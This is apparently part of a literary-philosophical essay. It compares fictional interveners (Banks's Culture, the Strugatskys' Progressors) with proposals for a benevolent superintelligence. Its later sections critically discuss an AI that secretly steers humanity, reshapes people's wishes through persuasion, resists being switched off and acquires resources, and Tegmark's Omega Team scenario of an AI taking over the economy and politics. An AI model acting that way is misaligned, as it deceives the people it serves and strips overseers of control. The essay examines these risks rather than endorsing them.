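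The Culture's Contact section deals with other civilizations, and its secret branch, Special Circumstances, does the spying and manipulation. Contact also follows and stops any Culture citizen who leaves to set himself up as God or Emperor of a backward planet. Its stated aim is to help other societies develop their own potential without turning them into miniature Cultures. That is more modest than the Progressors' goal, since Earth has decided in advance that every society should become communist.

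In an interview with Jude Roberts for Strange Horizons, Banks explained that he first needed the Culture as an employer for Zakalwe, the mercenary he had invented for "Use of Weapons". He wanted Zakalwe to be on the side of the good guys, so he imagined a decent society that hires such people for its "dirty but justified work". The justification always had something to do with statistics. Banks said that from the beginning, the Culture had to be able to prove, not just assert, that it was generally doing the right thing when it interfered without permission.

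Banks changes the premise about prediction in the opposite direction from Star Trek. Earth's historians trust their theory of stages even after events contradict it, while the Culture looks at how similar interventions turned out. This is a real improvement, because the Culture can learn from its record that it was wrong. Whatever its theory, an honest Mind would see if half the planets the Culture had helped were in ruins.

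The Culture's better forecasts do not make its methods more ethical. In "The Player of Games" (1988), it brings down a cruel empire by sending it a brilliant games player, Gurgeh. *Utopias Module Week 12* (2008), a set of university course notes, points out that Gurgeh has himself been manipulated. The same is true of the Strugatskys' Lev Abalkin.

The Culture's motives also look similar to those on the Strugatskys' Earth, where some of the restless people with too little to do flew off to other planets. In a line from "Consider Phlebas" that Banks quoted to Roberts, the one desire the Culture could not satisfy from within was "the urge not to feel useless". Banks admitted that at its worst the Culture is like the lady of the manor taking a basket of bread and sweets to the villagers, but he thought this was better than nothing and pointed out that the Culture had not caused their poverty.

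### Earth as a control case

A record of past interventions means little without a record of what happens to planets that get no help. A hundred planets may have grown richer and gentler after the Culture arrived, but they might have done so anyway. Medical researchers deal with this problem by comparing treated patients with an untreated control group.

In Banks's novella "The State of the Art" (1989), a Contact ship called the Arbitrary visits Earth in 1977, and its crew mixes with the population in disguise. One of them, Diziet Sma, wants the Culture to step in before humans destroy themselves. Another, Li, proposes destroying the planet with a small black hole. The Culture decides to leave Earth alone as part of a control group, so that it can compare Earth with the places where it interferes.

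The reasoning is scientifically sound but harder to accept ethically than Star Trek's ban, because Picard believes that help would do harm, whereas the Culture believes that help generally works. In a medical trial, doctors may leave some patients untreated when they don't know whether the treatment works, and they ask the patients first. The people of Earth in 1977 faced famines, dictatorships and many nuclear missiles, and the Culture didn't ask whether they would agree to be a control group. The best defence is that what the Culture learns from Earth may save far more people elsewhere, though someone living in Cambodia in 1977 might not have accepted that reason.

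A third member of the crew, Linter, falls in love with Earth as it is. He has the ship remove his Culture enhancements and refuses to leave. Sma thinks he is making a terrible mistake, but the ship lets him stay. Linter resembles Gag, who insisted on going back to a planet full of plague, but Linter wasn't born on the harsh world he chose, so his upbringing doesn't explain his choice.

Li is a Star Trek fan. Banks also told Roberts that his ships were not there "to be commanded in the Star Trek manner", because the crew hardly matters compared with the Mind. So Banks knew Star Trek and defined part of the Culture against it. No one has shown the same of him and the Strugatskys.

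### When the statistics go wrong

"Look to Windward" (2000) is about an intervention that failed. The Culture secretly meddled in the politics of the Chelgrians, a species with a rigid caste system, to make them more equal. Instead it set off a civil war between the castes, and billions died. The Culture then admitted what it had done.

Roberts asked Banks whether this meant that the statistical approach was fundamentally flawed. Banks said it didn't, and that it showed only that nobody gets it right every time, even with very good statistics and the best intentions. He said the disaster goes into the record and makes later interventions more cautious. He also stressed that the Culture feels very guilty and that the case is nearly unique.

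Banks is right that a single failure doesn't disprove a claim about averages. But rare disasters are exactly what a record is worst at revealing. Suppose that an intervention has a 99% chance of saving a million lives and a 1% chance of starting a war that kills 200 million. The expected result, in millions of lives, is

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 200 = −1.01,

so on average each attempt costs about a million lives. Yet a civilization that had tried it fifty times would have a 60% chance (0.99 to the fiftieth power) of never having seen a war. Its record would be perfect, and its policy would be terrible. After five hundred attempts the chance of a spotless record falls below 1%. The Culture has been around for nine thousand years and may have enough cases to learn from. The Institute of Experimental History, with a few planets and a few decades, does not.

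The Chelgrians have a different complaint, which is that the Culture didn't tell them the odds or let them decide. The Culture could say that the odds were good, but a patient considering a risky operation with good odds still gets to hear them and choose. Banks gives the Culture a much stronger premise about prediction than the Progressors have, but he doesn't strengthen the premise that preventing suffering matters more than self-rule.

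The Culture's confession also exposes it to revenge, because the Chelgrians now know whom to blame. Some of them send a widowed soldier, Quilan, to destroy the Mind that runs one of the Culture's orbiting rings, which would kill billions of its people. The plot fails, and the Culture sends a machine to kill some of the organisers in deliberately horrible ways. This may deter another attempt, but it seems inconsistent with the Culture's remorse for wrecking the Chelgrians' country.

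### Two agents who disagree

"Inversions" (1998) is the Banks novel closest to "Hard to Be a God". On a planet resembling late medieval Europe, a foreign woman named Vosill is doctor to King Quience of Haspidus. In another country, Tassasen, a man named DeWar guards UrLeyn, a general who has killed his king and rules as Protector. Neither narrator understands where the two foreigners come from. Banks never says they are from the Culture, and Jacobs says only that the book "may involve" it, but Banks hints at it strongly. When Vosill is about to vanish from a ship, she declines dinner with the captain because of "special circumstances".

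DeWar tells UrLeyn's young son about a land where every man was a king, and about two friends there who disagreed over whether to help more primitive peoples or leave them alone. The friends are evidently DeWar and Vosill. Vosill treats poor patients as well as the king and urges him to make reforms, while DeWar protects UrLeyn but otherwise doesn't interfere in how the country is run.

The results seem to favour Vosill. Quience lets commoners own farmland, sets up city councils and reigns for forty years, while Tassasen falls into civil war after UrLeyn's concubine Perrund murders him. But Perrund was working for Quience, who had ordered her to ruin UrLeyn so thoroughly that people would give up the idea of a state without a king. Vosill's reforming king therefore helped to cause Tassasen's collapse, so the outcomes are not simply a success for interference in Haspidus and a failure of restraint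 in Tassasen. DeWar also took a side, despite his restraint, by keeping UrLeyn alive. UrLeyn and his companions had raped Perrund and killed her family, which was her own reason for the murder.

Vosill's case departs from the premise that help must be secret. She conceals her origin, but she argues for her reforms to the king, who understands them and could refuse. Rumata never tries this with anyone who has power. Vosill is less open about how she is protected. Men who plan to kidnap and torture her tend to turn up dead, and she carries a dagger that is probably a Culture weapon, so Quience's courtiers cannot get rid of her, even if he may be free to reject her advice.

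In the blog review *Hard to Be a God* (2017), Resolute Reader is "certain" that Banks had the Strugatskys' novel in mind. Both books do have a disguised visitor, a feudal court and a torture chamber, but Banks had already been writing about secret agents on backward planets for a decade and could have reached this setting on his own. When Roberts asked about his influences, Banks acknowledged M. John Harrison and thought Ursula Le Guin was a possibility. He didn't mention the Strugatskys, but Roberts didn't ask about them.

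### Davydov's protest

Isai Davydov, a writer from the Urals, told an interviewer in 1998 that "Hard to Be a God" had prompted his novel "I Will Return in a Thousand Years" (1969), and that he wrote it as a protest. He said Rumata had ended up chopping off "savage heads" and had no right to do it.

In Davydov's novel, young couples from Earth go to the planet Rita to bring its Stone Age people straight to the 23rd century, without the wars and epidemics in between. Most of humanity has voted for the plan. Lenin had argued in 1920 that backward peoples could reach communism without going through capitalism, and Khoruzhenko notes that writers first cast doubt on this in Soviet science fiction. Davydov restored the hope that Saul had mocked in "Escape Attempt".

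He also took away the disguise. The settlers live on Rita openly and mean to stay, so they share many of the dangers. Their law forbids killing natives and sets a strange punishment for it. A settler who kills one must leave, join another tribe and become its "god", which means taking charge of its development.

In 1969 the plan was not working, though readers sometimes remember the book as the optimistic answer to the Strugatskys. The tribes reject the help and hunt down the settlers' women. The narrator, Sandro Tarasov, finds it absurd to defend himself against the people he came to save. By the end his wife and unborn child are dead, and he sets off to become a god to a tribe of his own.

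Success came only in the sequels, published in 2013. Tarasov returns after two centuries away to find a port city on the old campsite, with miles of clean concrete embankments, fountains and automatic cafés. Descendants of the tribes are now civilizing the planet's remaining savages. Davydov changed the premise about prediction by letting the prediction come true. The reasons to doubt it in the earlier book are stronger than the reasons to believe it in the sequels, because the tribe that refused everything in 1969 had a point of view, while the sequels mostly show the city's amenities.

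## The comparison with a superintelligence that manages humanity

Banks's Minds bring the Progressors' problem close to one that people now discuss outside fiction. Many researchers expect somebody to build a superintelligence, an artificial mind far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. If it wished people well, it would have to decide, roughly as Rumata did in Arkanar, how much to interfere and how much to tell anyone about its interference.

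Hardly anyone seems to have worked out this comparison in print, in English or Russian. Critics usually compare the Progressors with Bolsheviks, colonial officials or Soviet intellectuals. Smus brings up the Culture, but as another story about speeding up progress. *The Prospects of the Mankind in the Era of Technological Singularity* (Smolin, 2020), a review of the physicist Max Tegmark's book on AI in a Russian philosophy journal, never mentions the Strugatskys, although one of the book's scenarios has a machine secretly helping humanity. The comparison therefore has to start from the novels and from proposals by people who probably weren't thinking of them.

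### Tegmark's protector god

Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) describes twelve ways the future might turn out. One, which Tegmark calls the "protector god", features an AI that is roughly a Progressor who is never discovered. The AI knows almost everything and can do almost anything, and it tries to make people happy. It intervenes only in ways that let them go on feeling in control of their own destiny, and it hides so well that many of them doubt it exists.

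Tegmark also describes a "benevolent dictator", an AI that runs the world for people's good with everybody's knowledge. He sees two drawbacks in the protector god by comparison. It has to let some preventable suffering happen, because too many miracles would reveal its existence. It also can't hand over its technology, so people can use only what they can invent themselves with the help of subtle hints. It may even slow their science down so that they never become clever enough to notice it.

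The harm from this secrecy could be very large. Cancer kills roughly ten million people a year. If the protector god knew a cure and spent ten years leading researchers to it through lucky accidents in the laboratory, it would let up to a hundred million people die to protect its secret. The observers in Arkanar made the same kind of choice, but they were 250 people with a few helicopters and could say that they didn't know how to do better. A nearly all-powerful machine would have to argue that preserving people's feeling of control justified the deaths.

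Whether the feeling would be false depends on how often the machine interferes. A child who walks to school with a parent following out of sight still finds the way and crosses the roads without help. If the machine stepped in once a century, people would be running nearly all of their own affairs. But they would control only the choices it left to them. They could elect any government except one the machine considered disastrous, whose leader would lose because of a scandal it had secretly arranged. Iran's Guardian Council also removes candidates before voters can choose them, but Iranians know that the Council exists and can be angry with it.

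The best argument for such a guardian comes from a calculation in Tegmark's book that Smolin repeats. If the chance of an all-out nuclear war is 0.1% a year, the chance of one within 10,000 years is about 99.995%. A machine that only jammed the missiles would be worth having, and most people would probably agree to it if asked.

It is less clear why that machine should hide. One reason might be that governments would threaten each other more freely if they knew the missiles would never fly, much as Arata fought less hard once he was counting on a god. That is a drawback of openness, but a government can at least plan around a guardian whose limits it knows. A secret guardian would also leave people worrying about, and spending money on, a danger that no longer existed. COMCON-2's successors would have even less chance of finding it than COMCON-2 had of finding the Wanderers.

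### What humanity would want

The American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a different kind of benevolent machine in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The machine would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were more the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. It would then act where those wishes agreed. He proposed this because he didn't want the machine's programmers to decide what was good for everyone.

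Yudkowsky illustrates the idea of extrapolated wishes with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who gives him box B has ignored his words but done what he wanted, and Fred will agree as soon as he looks inside. Yudkowsky calls the gap between a person's present and extrapolated wishes "distance". Acting on the extrapolated wishes is harder to justify when they would be hard to explain to the person as he is now.

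Gag is a harder case than Fred. He admires the duke because he believes what the army taught him, so a Gag who knew more would probably stop admiring him, and that Gag would differ little from the actual one. But a Gag who also thought faster and had done more of his growing up among gentle people might want to stay on Earth and study botany. If a machine kept the actual Gag on Earth because this other Gag would have liked it there, it would be doing what Kornei decided not to do when he had a rifle pointed at him.

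Yudkowsky's list of aims for the project includes not hijacking the destiny of humankind and keeping humankind ultimately in charge of it. He wanted the machine to need more agreement the more narrowly it steered the future, and he wanted it to be easier for people's wishes to block an action than to bring one about. He also discussed a "last judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome once and could veto but not change it. If people's extrapolated wish was for no such machine to run their affairs, the machine was supposed to replace itself with something they did want or shut down.

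Budach asked God to leave people alone, and Rumata refused because he pitied them too much. Yudkowsky's machine would have to leave them alone if enough other people would agree with Budach after thinking it over. That is a good deal more respectful than Rumata's refusal. It is still odd that the machine wouldn't actually ask anyone. It would predict what people would want after reflection, and they would have to trust that the prediction was correct.

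In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky says that the "good guys" have the machine combine the "possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species" rather than putting their own values directly into it. These equilibria are the views people might settle on once their principles no longer conflicted with their judgments about particular cases. He thinks it unfair to describe this plan as declaring total war on the rest of humanity, and he has a point. He differs most from the Strugatskys' planners in that his programmers are supposed not to know how things should end up, whereas the Institute of Experimental History knows before its agents land that Arkanar should end up communist.

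The builders would still have to choose the procedure, including whether children count, how much knowledge to add before asking what a person would want, and whom that person is supposed to have grown up with. Gag would turn out differently if he grew up further in Alai than if he grew up further on Earth. A small group would be making these choices for several billion people, most of whom have never heard of the proposal. In later writing, Yudkowsky treated the proposal as an ideal for builders who could already give a superintelligence a very complicated goal and trust the result, rather than as a plan for the first superintelligence.

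People might also, on reflection, want not to be ruled, even kindly. Peace, health and plenty under such rule would then satisfy most of their wishes but go against one of the deepest. A machine that took their wishes seriously would have to help in a way that left them able to overrule it, and it might have to accept worse results.

### Ants and anteater farms

Gorbovsky thought that humans would be like ants to a truly advanced civilization. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, puts humans in the advanced civilization's place. He supposes that ants had found a way to make humans serve them, and asks what instructions would have produced a result the ants could call a success. The humans have to do what the ants want, as the ants' own concepts define it, which is how people usually think of controlling an AI.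 Conitzer assumes that the technical side works and that the humans obey.

He tells the story through imaginary memoirs. In the first, the humans build bridges for their ant colonies and spear anteaters with deep satisfaction. They never study anything else, so when the ants begin dying in large numbers, the humans don't know what to do. In the second, the humans are free to act as they like but still get their satisfaction from killing anteaters near the colonies, so they cover much of the land with anteater farms and release the animals beside the ants to spear them. Sometimes the humans are too slow, which saddens them. The ants cannot understand what an anteater farm is, even afterwards.

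The later memoirs put limits on the humans, and each limit costs the ants something.

| What the humans may do | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Study in their spare time, while helping only in the old ways | They identify a deadly fungus, and many colonies collapse |
| Tell the ants things, but not act | They can report food and predators but cannot explain infection |
| Take only actions that an ant would recognize | They lead infected ants away but may not use an antifungal |
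| Do anything that leaves the ant hill and its surroundings as they are | They fill other planets with laboratories to protect ants who don't know what a planet is |
| Work out what the ants would want if they understood everything | A council decides that they would like to travel at close to the speed of light |

The historians on Earth who watched Arkanar through Rumata's transmitter would recognize the first of these limits. The rules for observers are closer to the third, since Rumata may use gold, bribes and fast talking, which everyone in Arkanar understands, but not Earth's medicine on any scale. His payments to Vaga somewhat resemble the anteater farm, because they made it more profitable to hunt the scholars he wanted to save. Unlike Conitzer's humans, he got no pleasure from the hunts and would have stopped paying if he had thought he was causing them.

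The Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences, which plans the space travel, is a fairly good parody of proposals like Yudkowsky's. Its members are conscientious. They long ago gave up trying to talk to the ants about such matters, so they interpret what little they can observe, and they disagree about how to interpret it. Conitzer doubts that the question of what an ant would want from relativity has an answer.

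If he is right about the size of the gap, the novels understate the problem. Rumata could have taught Budach and Arata a great deal if he had tried, but nobody can teach an ant about fungal infection. A superintelligence might tell people everything it was doing and still leave them as uninformed as if it had said nothing.

But people, unlike ants, know there are things they don't understand. A patient who could never perform an operation can still decide against it after hearing that it kills one person in fifty. Similarly, a superintelligence might be unable to explain its physics to people but still able to tell them how likely a plan was to kill everybody, whether anyone could reverse it, and who would lose by it. That would be enough for many decisions, but not if the main danger were something people had no concept of, as ants have no concept of an anteater farm. Conitzer argues that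 people wouldn't be able to tell which kind of decision they were facing.

*What Success Might Look Like* imagines a better arrangement. Alice owns a company run by an AI called SuperMind, which does business with other superintelligences. The economy is far too complex for her to follow, but she is still meaningfully in control of the company and its AI, and her society is in control of its future. The essay aims to describe this condition, not to explain how to reach it. Ordinary shareholders are in a similar position, because they can dismiss the directors without understanding the engineering. Their power depends on courts and police who will make the directors leave, and it is hard to say who would force SuperMind to give up control.

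### Better forecasts

A superintelligence would probably be strongest at forecasting, the Institute's weakest area. It could make thousands of forecasts about harvests, epidemics and elections, and people could check how many came true. If it was rarely wrong by more than a percentage point or two, it would seldom blunder into a coup in which a ten-point error turns an expected gain in lives into an expected loss. One of the main objections to the Progressors would then be much weaker.

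A forecaster who also holds power can make his own predictions come true. Don Reba could have confidently predicted disorder in Arkanar on the night of the coup, because he had arranged it with Vaga. If a machine managed a society, a perfect record of predictions might mean that it understood people very well, or that it had stopped them from doing anything it hadn't predicted, which would be worrying. The record would be more reassuring if the machine had earned it before taking charge, on events it couldn't influence.

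An accurate forecast also does not determine which goals to pursue. Kornei correctly predicted when the war on Giganda would end, but a more precise prediction would not have consoled Gag.

### Changing what people want

When Budach asked God to change what people loved, the only method Rumata could think of was a rather crude one, hypnotic emitters on satellites. Otherwise he had to work against a culture's resistance to change from outside, which Smus calls civilizational inertia. This might not be much of an obstacle for a superintelligence that talked to most people every day. It could change a culture gradually through these conversations, with no single intervention that anybody could point to.

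A superintelligence tasked with satisfying people's wishes might also have an incentive to change them, because getting people to want what they already have is often easier than giving them what they want. Kikus the blacksmith, for example, would be easier to satisfy if he stopped minding his debt. Yudkowsky's proposal partly guards against this, because it starts from people as they are before the machine has influenced them. But if people talked with the machine every day, after a few years there would be nobody left whom it had not influenced.

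A machine that argued better than any human would not have to act in secret, because it could state its goals openly and win every discussion. Being persuaded is not in itself a loss of freedom, since a person who changes his mind because of a good argument has used his judgment. But if the machine could have persuaded him equally well of the opposite, his agreement would be strong evidence of its skill and very weak evidence that the plan was good. Similarly, the public on Saraksh agreed with the government under the influence of the towers, so their agreement was no evidence that the government was right. People could partly protect themselves by having rival systems argue each side, or by spending time away from the persuader before making the most important decisions.

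Even a machine that didn't alter people's wishes might leave them with little to do. Tegmark supposes, according to Smolin, that people will have to merge with machines or copy their minds into computers to avoid living like vegetables. Rumata expressed the same worry when he told Budach that people who got everything from a god's hands would become domestic animals. Tegmark's remedy has the same problem as Budach's request, since the people who adopted the remedy might not be much like those it was meant to save.

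### Makers, mistakes and recall

Nobody in Arkanar made Rumata or had any say in what he was like. If there is ever a superintelligence, people will make it, and this ought to give them a large advantage because they can test early versions, decide what it may do, and refuse to switch it on.

In practice, "people" would mean a few companies and governments. *Life 3.0* opens with a story about the Omega Team, a group that builds an AI far beyond human level and keeps it cut off from the internet so that it can't escape. As Smolin retells it, the group uses the AI to secretly take over the world's economy and then its politics, until the planet has a single government for the first time. Tegmark leaves open whether the team means to use this power well. Everyone else would take little comfort in the new rulers being from Earth. COMCON-2 spent years watching for aliens, but the secret society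 it found was made up of people from Earth.

The novels also take for granted that the Progressors mean well, which nobody can assume about a machine. Rumata, Sikorski and Kornei may be wrong, but they want the people around them to suffer less. Smolin notes that Tegmark doubts whether minds naturally become kinder as they become cleverer. Tegmark follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Tegmark also expects that a superintelligence would try to stay switched on and acquire resources whatever its main goal was, because it could achieve very little otherwise. It might also develop curiosity, and what it learned could lead it to change its main goal.

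A machine that resists being switched off also lacks the Progressors' best safeguard, which is that someone else can stop them. The Institute could send a submarine for Tafnat because it was much stronger than he was. Humanity would be much weaker than a superintelligence, so a mistake in the machine's goals might be permanent. Yudkowsky's last judge gets only one look, so the judge would help only with a mistake visible in advance.

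Tegmark's figure for nuclear war can be used to show what this does to the case for a guardian. At 0.1% a year, the chance of a war within a century is about 9.5%. Suppose that a guardian would prevent the war if its goals were right, and that one with the wrong goals would be as bad as the war. Suppose also that a century of research would bring the chance of wrong goals down to 10%. The total risk from waiting is then

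0.095 + 0.905 × 0.10 = 0.186,

or about 18.6%. If the chance of wrong goals today is 30%, it is much safer to wait. If it is 15%, it is safer to build the guardian now. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show that a builder who is too confident by fifteen points can turn the right decision into the wrong one. Several builders working separately would make things worse, for the same reason that the Institute forbids lone uprisings. The most optimistic of them would act first, and nobody could send a submarine.

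### What the developers' rules say

Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI companies, publish documents on how their models should behave. Both companies' rules about manipulation would forbid a protector god.

Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, sets a stricter standard of honesty than most people keep, ruling out even white lies. Claude is not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning. It may appeal to someone's emotions or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. According to the constitution, if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. Claude should also respect choices it would not make itself and, where a legal activity endangers only the person who wants to do it, lean towards letting that person decide.

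The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec prohibit the assistant from ever trying to steer users, directly or indirectly, in pursuit of its own agenda. They count psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as steering. If a request seems to go against the user's own long-term goals, the assistant should briefly point this out and then respect the user's decision, which is consistent with Mill's view that people may be advised but not compelled for their own good.

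Anthropic's remark about disclosure is close to Kant's publicity test, but it depends on whether the influencer is comfortable disclosing its influence. Someone who is sure of being right can be comfortable disclosing almost anything. Kornei, for example, calmly told Gag that Earth was ending his country's war. It would be safer to ask whether the person being influenced would object if he knew, and safer still to tell him and ask whether he objects.

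The companies do better on the more general test of whether a policy could survive being known. They have published the policy, and anyone can read it and complain, whereas the Institute never told Arkanar what its observers were allowed to do. But a published rule only describes what a company wants a model to do, and the model may not follow it. Reading the rule also doesn't give users a vote on the next version. Users can currently stop using a product they distrust, an option Arata didn't have with Rumata, but that would be little help if the product were running the country.
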